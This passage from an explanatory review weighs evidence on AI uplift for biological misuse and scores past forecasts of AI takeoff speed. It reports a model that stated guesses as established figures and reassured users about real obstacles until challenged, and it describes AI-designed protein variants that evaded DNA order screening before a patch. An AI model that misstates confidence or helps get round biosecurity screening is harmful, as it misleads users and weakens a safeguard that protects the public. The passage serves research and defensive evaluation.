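A new trial could help distinguish these explanations. 2026 models should raise completion rates considerably if the main problem was bad advice, but less if it was a lack of hands-on skill, until AI can watch people work and correct them or robots do the work.

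Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that society already relies too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected beginners to find hard. But no more than 7% of either group completed all three core tasks, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle in 2025, even with free equipment and eight weeks to practice.

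Trained biologists may also be a better group to study than novices, because they already have hands-on skill and can spot a bad answer, so AI needs to supply only what they lack. No published randomized trial appears to have tested AI help for trained biologists at the bench. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which trained scientists used Claude for research that Anthropic considered concerning enough to block. The cases don't show what the scientists intended or whether AI made the work easier.

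### AI-designed genomes and the screening of DNA orders

Language models mostly help people use existing knowledge, while biological design tools can produce something new. In 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed working genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. *Science* later published the work, and IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* (2026) lists the number of new genomes as 16. The researchers tested about 300 designs, most of which failed. They had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the design model's training data.

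This is evidence that AI can design a complete, functioning virus, but much weaker evidence that it could design one that causes a pandemic. Bacteriophages are small and well understood, and researchers can safely test hundreds of them in a dish. Nobody could test in a dish how well a virus spreads among people.

Until recently, using such tools took specialist training. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, general-purpose AI agents can now do some of the design work themselves, which gives more people access to it. Agents also let experts try far more designs, so AI may increase both the number of people who can do dangerous work and what the most skilled of them can achieve.

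Anyone who designs a genome on a computer still has to obtain the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences, and a 2025 study led by Microsoft tested whether AI could defeat this check. The researchers used AI protein-design tools to create more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs, and many went undetected. The researchers told the screening companies privately and helped develop a patch before publishing. With the patch, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work.

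The study is evidence about both attack and defense. Freely available AI tools had opened a hole in an important safeguard, and defenders found it and mostly closed it before anyone is known to have used it. This resembles the responsible disclosure of a software flaw. The work was done entirely on computers, so it is unclear how many of the altered proteins, including the 3% that the patched programs missed, would have been harmful.

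A patch also protects only the companies that use it, and a customer whom one company turns away can try another that doesn't screen. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes a US bill introduced in the spring of 2026 as the first serious bipartisan attempt to require screening by law.

Anthropic tests whether its models can get dangerous designs past screening. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic sees this as a sign of some ability but not of reliable success. It plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

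### What developers and governments concluded

Anthropic has one threshold for models that can help people with basic scientific training produce known weapons, and a second for models that can replace the rare experts who could develop new ones. It can't say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the first, so it treats the model as if it does. It applies filters, limits who can use the model without them, and protects the weights against theft. It considers the remaining risk of a catastrophe low but not negligible.

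Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold for new weapons. Biology experts who tried the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. None had yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The model rarely had new ideas. It also presented guesses as established figures and reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. Users with enough expertise caught these errors, while those without it built on them.

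MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for this conclusion and notes that it depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run. These evaluations are slow and expensive, and a handful of experts can disagree widely. For example, two of three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", the level for models that add no material danger beyond comparable open-weight models. This approach makes sense for a single release, because withholding Beam would not remove Kimi K3 from the internet. But if every developer compares its model only with those already public, each release can look harmless while the combined danger from open models keeps growing.

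Governments have been cautious for a reason similar to Anthropic's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote with the backing of more than 30 countries, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't establish that the models provide such help.

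Stricter safeguards for biology are a reasonable precaution, but a company that announces them has not necessarily found strong uplift. Its tests may have been too weak to rule uplift out, and the published trials fit that explanation better, at least for novices.

### Almost no measurements of defense

The trials of planning, knowledge and laboratory work all measure attack or the skills an attacker would need. None includes a defender who could notice suspicious purchases, detect an outbreak early or treat the people who fall ill. Amazon's experts estimated how likely the police were to stop a plan, but no one in the study acted as police. The offense premise requires both that AI makes attacks much easier and that defenses can't contain them, and even a perfect uplift trial would test only the first requirement.

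There is some evidence on individual defenses, and the screening patch is the clearest case. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines* (Cara, 2026) reports that AI also helped University of Cambridge researchers design a single vaccine against several coronaviruses, which passed its first safety trial in 2026. The vaccine appeared safe and produced an immune response, but larger trials still have to show that it prevents disease. After testing, someone still has to manufacture the vaccine and persuade people to take it.

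Anthropic included a rare defensive exercise in its assessment of Mythos 5.1. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise doesn't measure uplift because every team used AI, and the teams did not carry out their plans.

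Researchers could test attack and defense together without using anything dangerous. One team could order harmless DNA that companies have agreed to treat as forbidden, while the companies try to catch the orders. Researchers would vary which side has AI. They could also run simulated outbreaks and measure whether AI helps health agencies detect them sooner. Unlike the uplift trials, these tests would measure how much an attacker gains when the defender has the same tools.

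The evidence from biology so far partly supports the offense premise. AI has made expert knowledge much easier to get, and open-weight models have spread it well beyond the leading companies. The published evidence does not show that AI enables novices to produce a dangerous pathogen, and there is little evidence on what trained biologists can do with 2026 models.

Small trials also can't rule out rare successes. Suppose one novice in a thousand could succeed with AI and none could without it. A trial that gave AI to 75 novices would have only about a 7% chance of producing even one success, but if 100,000 people tried with AI in the real world, about 100 would succeed. Under the conditions Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that would be enough for a catastrophe.

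## Forecasts compared with what happened

People can usually interpret evidence after the fact to fit the view of takeoff they already held. Forecasts are a harder test because they are made before the outcome is known. If people with one view thought an event likely when others thought it unlikely, and it happens, that is some evidence for their view.

Forecasters can be wrong about the date of a change or about its shape, meaning whether it is gradual or sudden. Suppose someone expected AI to take over programmers' work gradually by 2035, and it did so gradually by 2028. The forecast was seven years off but correctly ruled out a jump. Someone who expected AI to do none of the work until 2028 and then all of it at once would have been right about the date but wrong about the shape. The abruptness premise is about shape and speed, so a wrong date is only indirect evidence about it.

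Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, separates when AGI arrives from how quickly it then changes the world. People can agree on the first and disagree completely about the second. She suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI do now expect AGI within a few years, but think it will take much longer to transform the physical world.

### The Olympiad odds

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff at length and looked for a forecast on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Nobody could score these forecasts soon. They also looked for near-term events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, and found none they clearly disagreed about.

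Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, for their bet. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal level at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). OpenAI also announced a gold-level result.

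A result favors one forecaster over another by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it (the *likelihood ratio*). Here the ratio is 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favor, which Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit." Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally would now give Yudkowsky's view 67% of the weight and Christiano's 33%. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor. One result like this is weak evidence, though ten independent ones would favor Yudkowsky by about 1,000 to 1. Christiano added that an even smaller adjustment would be reasonable because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

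Both men also thought the event unlikely. A commenter on Christiano's post gave it 30%, and by the same measure outscored Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky outscored Christiano. The clearest lesson is that both men expected this result later than it came.

Christiano wrote in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a loss would suggest that progress depends on how much engineering effort people put in rather than on smoothly scaling up machine learning. But he wrote that the result would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was almost no trend to depart from.

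A gold medal also depends on a cutoff score. AI had reached silver level at the 2024 Olympiad, and a steadily rising score would pass the gold cutoff in some year. Christiano had said he would change his view less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. Gemini scored 35 points, the equivalent of five of the six problems, and failed the sixth, which was the hardest. His separate forecast of a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025 therefore held up.

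The way AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad favors Christiano's side of the wider argument. Some commenters in 2022 expected a specialized program to win by solving the geometry and algebra problems by brute force. The systems that won gold in 2025 were language models, developed from the kind that Bensinger had declined to call a "baby AGI".

### Revenue without a boom

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says he expects weaker AI systems to radically transform the world before anyone builds powerful AGI. But Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

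AI companies' revenue fits his main expectation. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

The effects on other companies are smaller. By December 2026 a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown. Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

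World output is a poor early indicator because AI is still a tiny part of it. Annual revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. If that revenue tripled every year, it would equal about 2% of today's output after three years, 20% after five and 60% after six. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* likewise argues that AI can improve gradually and have no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it.

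The economic record gives Christiano only modest support. AI has become commercially important but has not radically changed the world, and output is still on the trend that Yudkowsky expects it to follow until the end.

Christiano's forecast has also changed. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. If people take several years to put a superintelligence to use, world output could still double over four years before it first doubles in one year, which is Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If they put it to use sooner, takeoff would be fast by that test, even if no AI model had ever made a large jump in capability.

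He also told Patel that there is very little chance of the transition looking smooth. In context, he meant that many things would go wrong in a short time, which is compatible with a smooth capability curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

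Todd's October 2026 post compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Developments the leaders predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
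| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solving a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | By November 2026 |

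The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The question gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of these, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Another is the Riemann hypothesis. In November the Lean communities certified a proof of it that Alpöge had found with Claude. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights.

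Some forecasts were too low, but Todd now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a model's odds of answering correctly double every three months, starting from a score of 2%, its score is 25% after one year and 84% after two. A straight line drawn through the first year would predict only about 47%, so the second year would look like a sudden leap even though the odds kept doubling at the same rate.

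Biologists and biosecurity experts also underestimated how soon AI would improve. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI reached that level. This risk forecast is almost impossible to check, because five years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 98.5% at the lower risk and 92.7% at the higher one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.06.

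### Cotra and Greenblatt

In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra revises a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. She had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. A few weeks later METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

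Her first guess was too low and her second may prove too high, since METR's November figure of about 40 hours falls between them. A doubling every four months from five hours in November 2025 gives 40 hours a year later, which would have been a better forecast than either.

Cotra had a reason to expect faster growth than that. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller pieces. Once AI can reliably do a week or two of work, one AI could plan a large project and hand the pieces to others, so time horizons might begin to grow faster than exponentially. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. The November figure does not show this acceleration yet.

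Greenblatt has been wrong in both directions. Early in 2025 he thought very fast progress was quite plausible. It didn't happen, so in August 2025 he lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. One more doubling at the recent pace would bring models to two weeks in early 2027, about a year earlier than he forecast.

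He also expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, as Mowshowitz reports. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply a factor of about 1.7. His forecast could still be right if the true speedup is near the bottom of METR's range.

### Forecasts that came too early

The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario.

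Company leaders have made bolder claims. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had resolved five of the 12 forecasts it tracks and judged four of those five wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its failure rate doesn't contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

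Anthropic's official forecast is still unresolved. According to Redwood Research, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast looks close to right in mathematics, but Anthropic still doesn't think a model can replace its researchers.

### Late, or wrong about the shape

Most of these errors were about timing. Forecasters expected higher benchmark scores, longer tasks and more revenue, but these came sooner than they predicted. *AI 2027* made the opposite error and predicted developments too early. Forecasters who extended the faster trend that began in 2024 would have done well, and Todd writes that his forecasts improved once he did so. If large jumps in general capability had been common, extending a trend would have worked badly.

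Mathematics is a partial exception. Researchers predicted that solving a famous open problem would take about 30 years, and within two years AI had solved hundreds of open problems. FrontierMath scores rose throughout, so AI's skill may have improved steadily until it passed the level that research requires. But the number of open problems AI had solved stayed very low and then rose suddenly.

Forecasts that put AI advances too late also give the abruptness premise some support, because governments and companies prepare for AI according to when they expect it. If a government plans for 2030 and the AI arrives in 2027, it has three fewer years to prepare, whether or not capabilities improved smoothly.

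### Dates for a superhuman AI researcher

The most important question about the shape of takeoff is how AI research will progress once AI does most of it, and few forecasts about this can be scored yet. METR ran a pilot study on it, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. METR was responding to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months, and to a trend that might lead AI agents to match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade.

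The AI Futures Project has revised its dated forecasts several times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that automates software engineering at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's dates very little. METR then published its findings from Anthropic, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates sharply.

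They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They reached similar dates in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
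| Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in productivity gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it appears, because they share much of their evidence, which comes largely from one company. METR also could not publish most of what it found informative, and staff reports of productivity have been unreliable before. Lifland and colleagues say that they wrote quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

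In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's full model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The forecasters got the February date by keeping only the runs in which this happened. If the model was wrong about something so basic, those runs may also be wrong about what comes next. The group looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

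The group expected the speedup to begin later than it did, and may also have underestimated how strongly better AI feeds back into research. The next few measurements of research speed could help separate these explanations. If the speedup levels off near 1.7, AI's contribution arrived early but did not keep compounding. If it keeps growing through 2027, the group's model underestimated the feedback.

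Other forecasters have reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that many people are only now making changes they should have made months ago. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%.

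If that explosion happens, the outcome will favor Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by a factor of at least 2.5, and if it doesn't, the outcome will favor Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6. Their forecasts for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
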